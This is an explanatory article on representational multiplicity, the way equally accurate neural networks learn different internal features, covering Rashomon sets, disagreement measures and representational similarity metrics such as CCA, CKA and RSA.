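# Representational Multiplicity: Measuring How Much Learned Features Differ Among Equally Accurate Neural Networks

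## What it means for equally accurate networks to have different features

Representational multiplicity is the difference in internal representations among neural networks that perform the same task equally well. For example, two networks can classify the same photographs with the same accuracy but process them differently. *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term to distinguish this difference from disagreement in the networks' answers. This matters because researchers often study the inside of a single trained network, and what they find may be absent from another network trained on the same task.

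### A small classifier, trained twice

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, by multiplying the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adding up the results and usually applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit the known answers for a set of examples.

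*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) uses a network that sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into ten classes. Two layers of small filters scan the image, a layer of 128 neurons follows, and an output layer produces one score per digit. Recording the 128 activations for each of 2,000 test images gives a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. This table is the 128-neuron layer's representation, as defined in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). It depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the network.

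*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers mean by "feature". One is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Another is a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. A third is a node in a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Older work often treated single neurons as features. The common idea is that the network encodes a property of the input, such as a closed loop in a handwritten digit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a feature's activation predict the property and causally influence what the network does.

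Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier, changing only the seed for the starting weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy. The researchers then measured the distance between every pair of 1,000 test images in each layer's activations. If two networks organise the images alike, the 499,500 distances in one should correlate with those in the other. In the first layer they largely did. In the last of the nine layers compared, the distances in one network explained on average only 44% of the variance in another's.

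In another experiment, Mutlu trained the digit classifier twice from the same starting weights. One run trained on the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other reversed that order. Both then finished on the same stream of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 such pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. These paired networks still gave different answers on about 3% of the test images, and their representations averaged about 0.86 on a similarity score where 1 means a perfect match. The networks are small and the task is easy, but the results show that similar accuracy does not guarantee the same predictions or representations.

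### Breiman's hundred runs

The observation is older than deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalled running a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with fresh random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, "each of which gave a different picture", with about equal error on test data. (A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves.)

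Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same crime. The term applies to any kind of model, and Breiman's simplest example is linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 to predict an outcome, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three possible equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so which variables seem to matter depends on the equation.

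A regression equation shows which variables the model uses, but the neural network experiment is harder to interpret. Breiman described it in two sentences, without giving the size of the network or the rule for telling one minimum from another. Distinct minima have different weights, but his description doesn't establish whether the 32 networks also differed in their activations or outputs. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, ran an updated version with modern networks for images, news text and urban sounds, and found that networks with statistically indistinguishable accuracy gave widely different scores to the same input.

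In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of this multiplicity into three groups. First, the data may be too scarce or noisy to distinguish similar models. Second, the problem itself may have many minima or lack a variable needed to distinguish the models. Third, the training procedure introduces chance differences, such as those in the starting weights. More data of the same type removes only the multiplicity caused by scarcity and noise, so Breiman's runs might still have differed with a larger dataset.

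### Different answers and different insides

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) says that a prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when almost equally good models can make conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 cases, with 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no properties. A case belongs to the positive class if it has exactly one of the properties. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. It can do this in four ways, each misclassifying a different group. The four resulting classifiers are all 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree on 50 cases. Marx and colleagues also found conflicting predictions in real data. On the COMPAS records of reoffending, one model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but disagreed with it about over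 17% of the people.

Representational multiplicity concerns the activations. Heljakka and colleagues define it as variation in the internal representations of models with equivalent error, excluding transformations they regard as trivial. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses a related term, procedural multiplicity, for equally accurate models with different internal processes. This term is broader because it also covers pairs such as a random forest and a linear model, which have no layers to compare.

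Heljakka and colleagues show how equally accurate networks can disagree, using three inputs whose true classes are A, B and C. If one network predicts A, B, B and another predicts A, C, C, each is right twice, but they disagree on two inputs. Two networks can also make the same three predictions while depending on different features. Suppose two networks predict whether a picture shows an apple. Each has a single hidden neuron and predicts "apple" when that neuron's activation is above 0.5. The neuron responds to redness in network 1 and to roundness in network 2.

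| Picture | Network 1 (redness) | Network 2 (roundness) | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole red apple | 0.9 | 0.9 | apple |
| Red apple cut in half | 0.9 | 0.6 | apple |
| Banana | 0.1 | 0.1 | not an apple |

The networks give the same answers for all of these pictures, so there is no predictive multiplicity on them. But their representations differ. Network 1 has the same activation for both apples, while network 2's activation for the cut apple falls between its activations for the whole apple and the banana. This difference would lead the networks to give different answers for a green apple with redness 0.1 and roundness 0.9.

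The example also depends on the cut apple. If it were replaced with a second whole red apple, the two networks would have identical activations on all three pictures, and no comparison of those activations could tell them apart, even though one network responds to colour and the other to shape. Finding no difference on a sample of inputs is therefore weak evidence of shared features if the properties in question always appear together in the sample.

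If two networks disagree about the same picture, something inside them must differ, because an ordinary classifier performs fixed arithmetic once it is trained. Heljakka and colleagues conclude that predictive multiplicity implies representational multiplicity. Klabunde and colleagues add a necessary exception for cases where the whole difference lies in the final classification layer. For example, two networks could measure redness with identical activations but classify the same red apple differently because one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other 0.95. If the final layer cannot account for the disagreement, the representations must differ somewhere earlier in the network.

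Two networks can have different features and still agree on every possible input. If we add to network 1 a second hidden neuron that measures roundness, and set that neuron's outgoing weight to zero, the enlarged network holds information that the original lacks, yet the two agree on every possible picture. Heljakka and colleagues claim that any representational multiplicity will show up as disagreement on some potential input, which fits the green apple example but is too strong as a general rule. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved a more general result for two-layer linear networks, which leave out the non-linear step. The hidden layer can carry information that the task does not need, and suitable output weights cancel its effect, so many different representations can produce the same function.

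Whether that unused roundness neuron counts as a feature depends on the definition. By the causal standard of Barez and colleagues, it does not, because changing its activation does not change the network's behaviour. A comparison of activations will still detect it, so a measured difference between two networks can include both features that affect their outputs and information that is present in the layer but unused.

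### Weights, representations and functions

Much of the confusion around Breiman's 32 minima comes from conflating a network's weights, representation, and function. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The representation is the table of activations for a chosen set of inputs. The function is the mapping from every possible input to an output. The weights determine both the representation and the function, but different weights can produce the same representation, and different representations can produce the same function.

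Reordering neurons is the simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function. If two of the 128 neurons in Mutlu's layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the lists of weights look different and two columns of the activation table are exchanged, but the distances and angles between images stay the same. Each output score is a sum of the same terms in another order, so the function is unchanged. There are more than 10^215 ways to order 128 neurons, so two networks that differ only in order could look unrelated when compared number by number. Heljakka and colleagues therefore do not count a reordering as a different representation, and most measures of representational similarity ignore the order of neurons.

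Other changes are harder to wave away. In a two-layer linear network, an input x produces hidden activations h = W₁x and an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. Pick any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, and since Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, it equals the old output for every x. The hidden activations, however, are now Qh. If Q is a rotation, all the distances between inputs survive. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, inputs that used to be neighbours may end up far apart. (The non-linear step in most practical networks acts on each neuron separately, so there a general Q would alter the function. Reordering still works, and with the common step that sets negative values to zero, so does multiplying one neuron's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.)

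Heljakka and colleagues treat linear transformations as trivial, so they would not count the stretched representation as different, though they concede that "trivial" leaves room for interpretation. Someone who cares about which inputs lie close together would count it as different. A measured amount of representational multiplicity therefore means little unless one knows which transformations the measurement ignores.

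### The task or the training run

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one digit classifier that responds to closed loops. If the same feature appears in networks trained from other seeds, then something the runs share, mainly the task and its data, probably favours it. If it doesn't, the finding is only about that one training run. The measurements are meant to help researchers judge which is the case.

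In the ten networks of Mehrer and colleagues, the arrangement of images within a category recurs much less from seed to seed than the arrangement of the categories themselves. In the last layer, the networks shared 44% of the variance in distances between individual images, but 88% when activations were first averaged within each category. Writing for neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain, Mehrer and colleagues suggested basing inferences on groups of networks.

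Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks compute their outputs, face the same problem. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where their representations also converge. They find better support for the weak version. If only the weak version holds, even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to others.

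A feature can also seem to be missing from a second network because of the method used to find it. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are themselves trained from a random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), whose experiments include autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2, reports that some units rarely reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed, although these unstable units concentrate in regions of activation space that do recur. A researcher therefore needs to know how often the method fails to find the feature again when rerun on the first network before concluding that the second network lacks it.

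## How a set of equally good networks is assembled

Before anyone can compare the features of equally good networks, they need a rule for which networks count as equally good. The usual rule defines a Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given class whose performance lies within a chosen tolerance of the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write this as

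R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of model f on data kept out of training, L* is the lowest loss of any model in F, and ε is the tolerance. The loss can be any score for which lower is better, such as the percentage of wrong answers.

For a neural network, F contains every possible setting of the weights, so nobody can list the whole set or know L* for certain. Researchers instead train a pool of networks and keep those within ε of the best one in the pool, which gives an empirical Rashomon set. If five networks have error rates of 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.4%, and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, the first three qualify. Adding a sixth network with an error rate of 1.7% would lower the cut-off from 2.5% to 2.2% and disqualify the third.

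### How each choice changes the set

The tolerance varies widely across papers. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepts any model whose mean squared error is within 15% of the lowest. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which studies action prediction in driving scenes, requires at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of its boosted decision-tree models met that standard, but only 32 of its 116 graph neural networks did.

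The choice of performance metric can reverse the ranking of two models. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, compare two classifiers with log losses of 0.41 and 0.42. Log loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The first classifier is slightly better by this metric, but the second is slightly better at ranking cases by risk and at matching its probabilities to observed frequencies.

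Whether two networks count as equally good also depends on the dataset used to compare them. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, study organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. Suppose two networks differ in accuracy by 0, 0 and 3 percentage points at three hospitals of equal size. With a tolerance of 1 point, they count as equally good on average but not at the third hospital.

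In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) say that most formal work fixes the model class and the training data and judges equality by loss alone. They propose a broader definition, in which two models are equal if they are within a threshold of each other on each of several metrics. Because this definition compares models two at a time, two networks can each equal a third without equaling each other. With a threshold of 1 point, for example, a network at 97.8% accuracy equals one at 97.0% and one at 98.6%, but those two do not equal each other. Measuring every network against the same reference avoids this problem.

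### Equal accuracy, equal loss and equal predictions

Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every image and another gives it 0.6, both are 100% accurate, but their log losses are about 0.01 and 0.51. Requiring equal loss would keep these two networks out of the same set, but two networks with equal loss could still make their mistakes on different images.

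Even if a set includes only networks that predict the same class for every input, their probabilities can still differ. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe two classifiers that make the same yes-or-no predictions, yet one gives a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40%. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) uses a stricter standard. It trains several decision-making policies to imitate the same expert, then verifies that they behave identically in the task, so any remaining differences must be internal. Studies of image classifiers usually require only similar accuracy and report how far the predictions differ.

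Three measures of that difference are common:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set contradicts a baseline model. Apicella and colleagues use a version without a baseline, which counts an input if any two models disagree on it.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of inputs on which any single model contradicts the baseline.
- **Disagreement** is the probability that two models drawn at random from the set give different answers to an input.

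Marx and colleagues introduced ambiguity and discrepancy. Their four classifiers with 75% accuracy have a discrepancy of 50% but an ambiguity of 100%, because at least one classifier gives a different prediction for every case. On the COMPAS records, with a tolerance of 1%, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%.

Ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as the set grows, because an image counts fully towards it even if only one network disagrees with the rest. If that is one network out of ten, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree on the image, or 20%. If it is one out of 100, only 2% of pairs disagree. Apicella and colleagues found ambiguity of up to about 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in pools of 100 networks. Two of those networks could typically disagree on far fewer than half of the photographs.

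When two classifiers give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 86% accurate, so a typical pair could disagree on at most about 28% of images. For two networks with 98% accuracy, the limit is 4%. Actual disagreement is often lower. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that disagreement roughly equals the error rate when the networks' combined confidence matches how often they are right, which would be about 2% for networks with 98% accuracy. High accuracy does not put a similar limit on how much the networks' representations differ.

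Small differences in probability can also inflate all three measures. Hsu and Calmon point out that a model that gives two classes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 predicts the opposite class from a model that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, even though the models almost agree.

### Setting the tolerance

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy contains some chance error. For accuracy p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 98% on 10,000 images, this is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.27 points either way. A tolerance of 0.1 points could therefore exclude networks by chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

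Lockfisch and colleagues derive the tolerance from this uncertainty instead of using a fixed figure such as 1%. They trained 50 networks for each combination of network design and medical dataset. In each pool, they found the error rate at which the 95% confidence interval would stop overlapping with that of the lowest error rate. The results for ResNet50, a common image classifier, show how much the cut-off depends on the test set.

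| Images | Number in test set | Lowest error | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 1,000 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 9.6% | 21.8% |

All 50 ResNet50 networks qualified as equally good on breast ultrasound, although their accuracies differed by up to 16%. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because a test with only 156 images could miss a large difference.

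Comparing separate confidence intervals also wastes information, because both networks are tested on the same images. McNemar's test uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose network A alone is right on 120 of 10,000 images, network B alone is right on 80, and both are wrong on 100. Their accuracies are 98.2% and 97.8%, and their confidence intervals overlap. But if the networks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

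The choice of test greatly affected Lockfisch and colleagues' results for abdominal CT. Of the 50 networks with the ConvNeXt design, 48 qualified under the interval rule, but under McNemar's test only 6 of the other 49 were indistinguishable from the best network on the test images. Researchers can rely less on one cut-off by repeating the analysis at several, as Apicella and colleagues did with ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

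### Finding networks that qualify

According to Heilmann and colleagues, the most common method is to retrain from scratch with new seeds and reject any network outside the tolerance. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan's *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks with different starting weights ended in different modes, or separate regions of low loss, and made noticeably different predictions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) likewise describes networks with different starting weights and data orders as reliably ending in different regions.

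How much the networks in the pool vary depends on what the seed controls. Lockfisch and colleagues started every network from the same pretrained weights and randomised only a new final layer, so all 50 began with the same hidden features. Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the data order and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) separately. On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets but the highest ambiguity, so the number of networks that qualify is a poor guide to how much they differ.

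Even a large pool contains only the kinds of network that its training procedure tends to produce. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that existing methods, including training with new random seeds, give limited insight into other ways of reasoning that the data support. Parikh describes an alternative that rewards networks during training for differing from one another. The resulting networks recognised tigers through different concepts, such as stripes, hunting or the jungle.

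Networks learn at different speeds, so another option is to stop each run when it reaches a common accuracy. This keeps runs that a fixed training length would leave outside the tolerance. However, some differences in features may then arise because one network trained longer. Accuracy also fluctuates during training, so stopping at the first score of 98% tends to select a temporary high. Researchers can check for this by measuring accuracy on data not used to decide when to stop. Saving several versions of one network during a single run takes less computation, but Fort and colleagues found that the predictions of such versions cluster within one mode.

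Dropout-based exploration avoids retraining altogether. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) takes a trained network, randomly removes or rescales parts of it, and keeps the altered versions whose loss stays within the tolerance. The dropout rate p controls how much the loss rises. In a linear model that predicts a number, the expected rise in squared error, compared with multiplying every weight by 1 − p, is

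p(1 − p) Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

where wⱼ is the weight on input variable j and xᵢⱼ is the value of that variable in example i. A small p therefore keeps the altered models close to the original in performance. On six small datasets, the method produced models roughly 30 to 300 times faster than retraining and usually found more predictive multiplicity at the same tolerance. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also recommends it as a cheap substitute for retraining.

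Adversarial weight perturbation deliberately searches for networks that disagree. Hsu and Calmon choose an input and a class, then adjust a trained network's weights to raise the score for that class until the loss reaches the tolerance. They repeat this for every class and input, so ten classes and 10,000 images would require 100,000 searches. The method found larger differences in scores than those among 100 networks trained from different seeds. It is well suited to finding how far a prediction could change, but another training run would not typically produce the networks it finds.

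Dropout and adversarial perturbation both search near one trained network, so they can miss solutions that rely on different features. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* acknowledges that its method may do worse than retraining for very large model classes, and suggests retraining a few networks first and then exploring around each. Changing only the final layer is even less useful for studying representations, because it leaves every hidden activation unchanged.

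*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration* and Hsu and Calmon both warn that any partial search underestimates multiplicity. This is true of ambiguity and discrepancy, because adding a network to the set cannot lower either one if the baseline stays the same. Average disagreement can rise or fall, because the missing networks may be more or less alike than the sampled ones.

### Counting networks rather than pairs

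Larger pools of networks give more precise estimates. Apicella and colleagues repeatedly resampled their pools to see how much the share of qualifying networks varied. The standard deviation of that share was typically 9.7 percentage points for pools of ten networks and 3.2 points for pools of 100.

Researchers usually compare representations in pairs, which can make a small pool of networks look larger than it is. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network affects a fifth of the results. Suppose the difference within each pair is the sum of independent contributions from its two networks, each with variance σ². The average over all pairs then has variance 0.4σ². Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give a variance of 2σ²/45, or about 0.044σ², and a standard error that is a third of its correct value.

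Resampling whole networks avoids this error. The researcher draws ten networks from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages the differences over all pairs except those that match a network with itself. Repeating this many times shows how much the average would vary with a different pool.

### Which differences more data would remove

Parikh calls the three groups of causes statistical (scarce or noisy data), structural (the problem itself) and procedural (the way people train models). More data reduces only the statistical causes. The gap between measured and true performance is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures the flexibility of the model class. A hundred times as much data makes this upper limit ten times smaller, and with unlimited data the statistical causes disappear.

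The apple classifiers can illustrate a structural cause. If every apple in the training data is red and round, and nothing else is red or round, more such pictures will never show whether a network should rely on colour or shape. A picture of a green apple would, but that is a different type of data. Parikh also treats minima that differ only in the order of neurons as structural.

Procedural causes include the starting weights, the stopping point and restrictions on the model class. In principle, better optimisation or a broader model class could reduce their effect.

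The categories overlap in practice. Different starting weights are a procedural cause, but they often lead to different networks because the problem has many minima, a structural cause. Training pools of networks on increasingly large samples of the same data can help identify the statistical part, which should shrink as the samples grow. This test is harder to interpret for predictions, because larger samples usually also reduce the error rate, which lowers the maximum possible disagreement.

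## Comparing whole layers of activations

If we compared two networks by subtracting one table of activations from the other, merely reordering the neurons would count as a difference. We also couldn't subtract the tables if one layer had 128 neurons and the other had 256, because they would have different numbers of columns.

Researchers therefore first choose which transformations to treat as trivial. The main options are to ignore only the order of the neurons, to ignore rotations too, or to ignore every invertible linear map. A suitable measure then gives a perfect score to any two representations that differ only by a trivial transformation, a property that Klabunde and colleagues call invariance.

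### The case for each invariance

Ignoring only the order of neurons makes sense if individual neurons have a meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) in which one number places the word on a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the embeddings would blend that scale with others. Measures that match neurons one to one also ignore only the order of neurons.

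Rotations and reflections mix neurons together but preserve every distance and angle between inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that the way networks learn is a reason for similarity measures to ignore these changes. Training usually starts from random weights that favour no direction, so rotating the activations leaves the likely course of training unchanged. Stretching the activations changes it, because training tends to make the fastest progress along directions with the most variance. The paper also finds that networks with different starting weights have similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and a measure that ignores stretching would miss this similarity.

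The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer can undo it. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) points out that a layer's activations typically go through a linear map plus a constant before the network uses them again. Some theoretical results also determine a network's representation only up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) therefore tests whether a linear map relates the representations of two trained networks, using a measure that ignores such maps.

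This broader invariance is a problem when there are few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives all representations the same score if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent. With 100 images and 128 neurons, for example, some invertible linear map will turn almost any table of activations into almost any other, so both must get the same score. Even a full training set can be too small, because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training images.

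A measure that was invariant to even more transformations would be useless for comparing layers. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, doesn't change under any invertible transformation. In a network whose layers are all invertible, it is therefore the same for every pair of layers, however differently the two layers represent the inputs.

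Which differences to ignore depends on the question. If two networks' activations differ only by a linear map, a linear classifier could in principle extract the same information from either. But a researcher who cares about the distances between inputs in activation space should ignore only rotations and overall scale.

### How the measures work

In the formulas below, X and Y are the activation tables of two layers for the same n inputs. The first step is always to subtract each column's mean, so that adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the result. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ‖X‖_* is the sum of X's singular values, which are the factors by which X stretches space along perpendicular directions.

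**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This correlation is ρ₁. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has used up the p neurons of the narrower layer. The score is the average:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

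The first step in computing CCA is to whiten each layer, transforming it so that all its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations are the singular values of the product of the two whitened tables. Because whitening removes any stretching, invertible linear maps don't change the CCA correlations.

It also gives a direction with 0.01% of the variance as much weight as one with 50%. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* warns that random noise can then produce spuriously high correlations.

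**Singular vector CCA (SVCCA)** is meant to avoid this by discarding the low-variance directions first. It finds the principal components of each layer, keeps enough of them to explain a set share of the variance, usually 99%, and runs CCA on those. The cut-off varies between papers, so their scores are not always directly comparable. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), for example, keeps the top ten components of each representation. Unlike CCA, SVCCA can be affected by linear maps, because stretching a direction can change which components it keeps.

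**Orthogonal Procrustes** rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. It finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖_F. Dividing each table by its own norm beforehand removes differences in overall scale. The squared distance that remains after the best rotation is then 2 − 2s, where s is the normalised Procrustes similarity:

s = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F)

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience and doesn't require aligning neurons. It builds a representational similarity matrix (RSM) for each network, which is a table of the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs. For n inputs, it then correlates the n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs in one network's table with those in the other's. Mehrer and colleagues compared their ten image classifiers this way, and the 44% of variance that the last layers shared corresponds to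 a correlation of about 0.66.

The similarity measure used in the table affects which transformations of the activations can change the RSA score. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version correlates the activations of two inputs across neurons. A rotation can change these correlations and therefore the score, but it does not change a score based on Euclidean distances.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares tables of similarities between inputs. In its linear form, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activations, so the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and rescales the total so that identical tables score 1:

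linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The numerator gives the same total in this form but can take much less computation, because it compares neurons instead of pairs of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues also showed how CKA relates to CCA. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations adds up the overlaps between the principal components of X and Y with equal weights, while CKA weights each overlap by the variances of the two components, so high-variance components count for more.

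### One stretched axis, several scores

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents four inputs as the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). This representation is centred and whitened. A second layer is identical except that its first neuron's activations are three times as large, so its four points form a rectangle.

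For this pair, XᵀX, XᵀY and YᵀY are diagonal matrices with entries (4, 4), (12, 4) and (36, 4). Linear CKA is therefore (144 + 16) / (√32 × √1,312) = 0.78. Normalised Procrustes similarity is (12 + 4) / (√8 × √40) = 0.89. Mean CCA is 1.00, because each axis of the square correlates perfectly with an axis of the rectangle.

| Measure | Score for the stretched copy |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1.00 |
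| Normalised Procrustes similarity | 0.89 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation of distances | 0.56 |

The CCA, Procrustes and CKA scores would be the same for any whitened two-dimensional representation, while the RSA scores depend on the four inputs. The square has sides of length 2 and diagonals of length 2.83. The rectangle has two sides of length 6, two of length 2, and diagonals of length 6.32. The diagonals are still the longest distances, so the rank correlation stays fairly high, but the ordinary correlation drops because two of the sides are now almost as long as the diagonals.

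All of these scores are valid. The two forms of CCA give different scores from the other measures because they ignore the stretch. CKA and Procrustes ignore the same transformations but still give different scores, because Procrustes adds up the stretch factors (3 and 1) and CKA adds up their squares (9 and 1). The mismatch between the two axes therefore has a larger effect on CKA.

The example also shows why a score of 0.78 does not mean "78% the same". Stretching the first axis can never bring CKA or Procrustes similarity below 0.71 for this pair, because one of the two axes always matches. If the original representation had 100 equal axes instead of two, stretching one axis without limit would bring both scores down to 0.10.

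### Agreement on a single input

All of these scores summarise a whole set of inputs, so they don't show which pictures two networks represent differently. Nearest-neighbour agreement can. For a given picture, one finds the k most similar pictures in a shared reference collection according to each network, then counts how many appear in both lists. With one chosen network and M − 1 others, the agreement for picture x is

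NA(x) = (1 / (M − 1)) × Σₘ |N₀(x) ∩ Nₘ(x)| / k

where N₀(x) is the chosen network's list of neighbours and Nₘ(x) is the list from network m. If k is 50 and the chosen network shares 20 neighbours with one network and 30 with another, the agreement is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. A related measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the shared neighbours by the number of different pictures in the two lists combined. Twenty shared neighbours would then score 20/80, or 0.25, instead of 0.4. Averaging either measure over many pictures gives a score for the whole layer.

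*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether one model is enough to predict this agreement. The paper uses the term "Rashomon Representation" for disagreement between models about how to represent an input. The study used photographs from ImageNet, with k set to 50. The models in the basic experiment were CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and a classifier trained on labelled images. The researchers measured how much the models agreed on each photograph, then trained a small network to predict that agreement from one model's representation.

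Across six choices of model, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement on new photographs ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. The predictions accounted for about 49% to 59% of the variation in agreement between photographs, so disagreement was far from random. These correlations may be high partly because the model that supplied the representation also supplied one of the neighbour lists in every comparison. Using CLIP's representation to predict agreement among three other models gave a correlation of 0.58. A predictor trained on ImageNet and applied to nine other image collections gave correlations from 0.41 on satellite images to 0.66 on aircraft.

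The study does not isolate differences among equally good networks. Its models differed in their training data and objectives, and some also differed in architecture. The researchers did not select them for equal performance. Repeating the experiment on networks retrained with only the seed changed could show whether the same photographs still cause disagreement.

### Where scores mislead

Unrelated representations can look similar when there are few inputs relative to the number of neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA score of two independent representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. For random activations with equal variance in every direction, the score is about p / (n + p), where p is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs, so two unrelated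 layers of 128 neurons would score about 0.06 on 2,000 images but 0.56 on 100.

CCA is affected even more. After centring, activations on 100 inputs span at most 99 dimensions. Two layers with 64 neurons each must therefore share at least 64 + 64 − 99 = 29 directions, so at least 29 of their 64 correlations equal exactly 1, even if the activations are pure noise. Nearest-neighbour agreement is much less vulnerable. For unrelated representations, its expected value with k neighbours among n inputs is k / (n − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

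This bias can create a trend where none exists, because larger models tend to have wider layers. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on a shared representation as they grow. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. These models were not equally accurate, but the same bias would affect a study of whether wider networks have less representational multiplicity.

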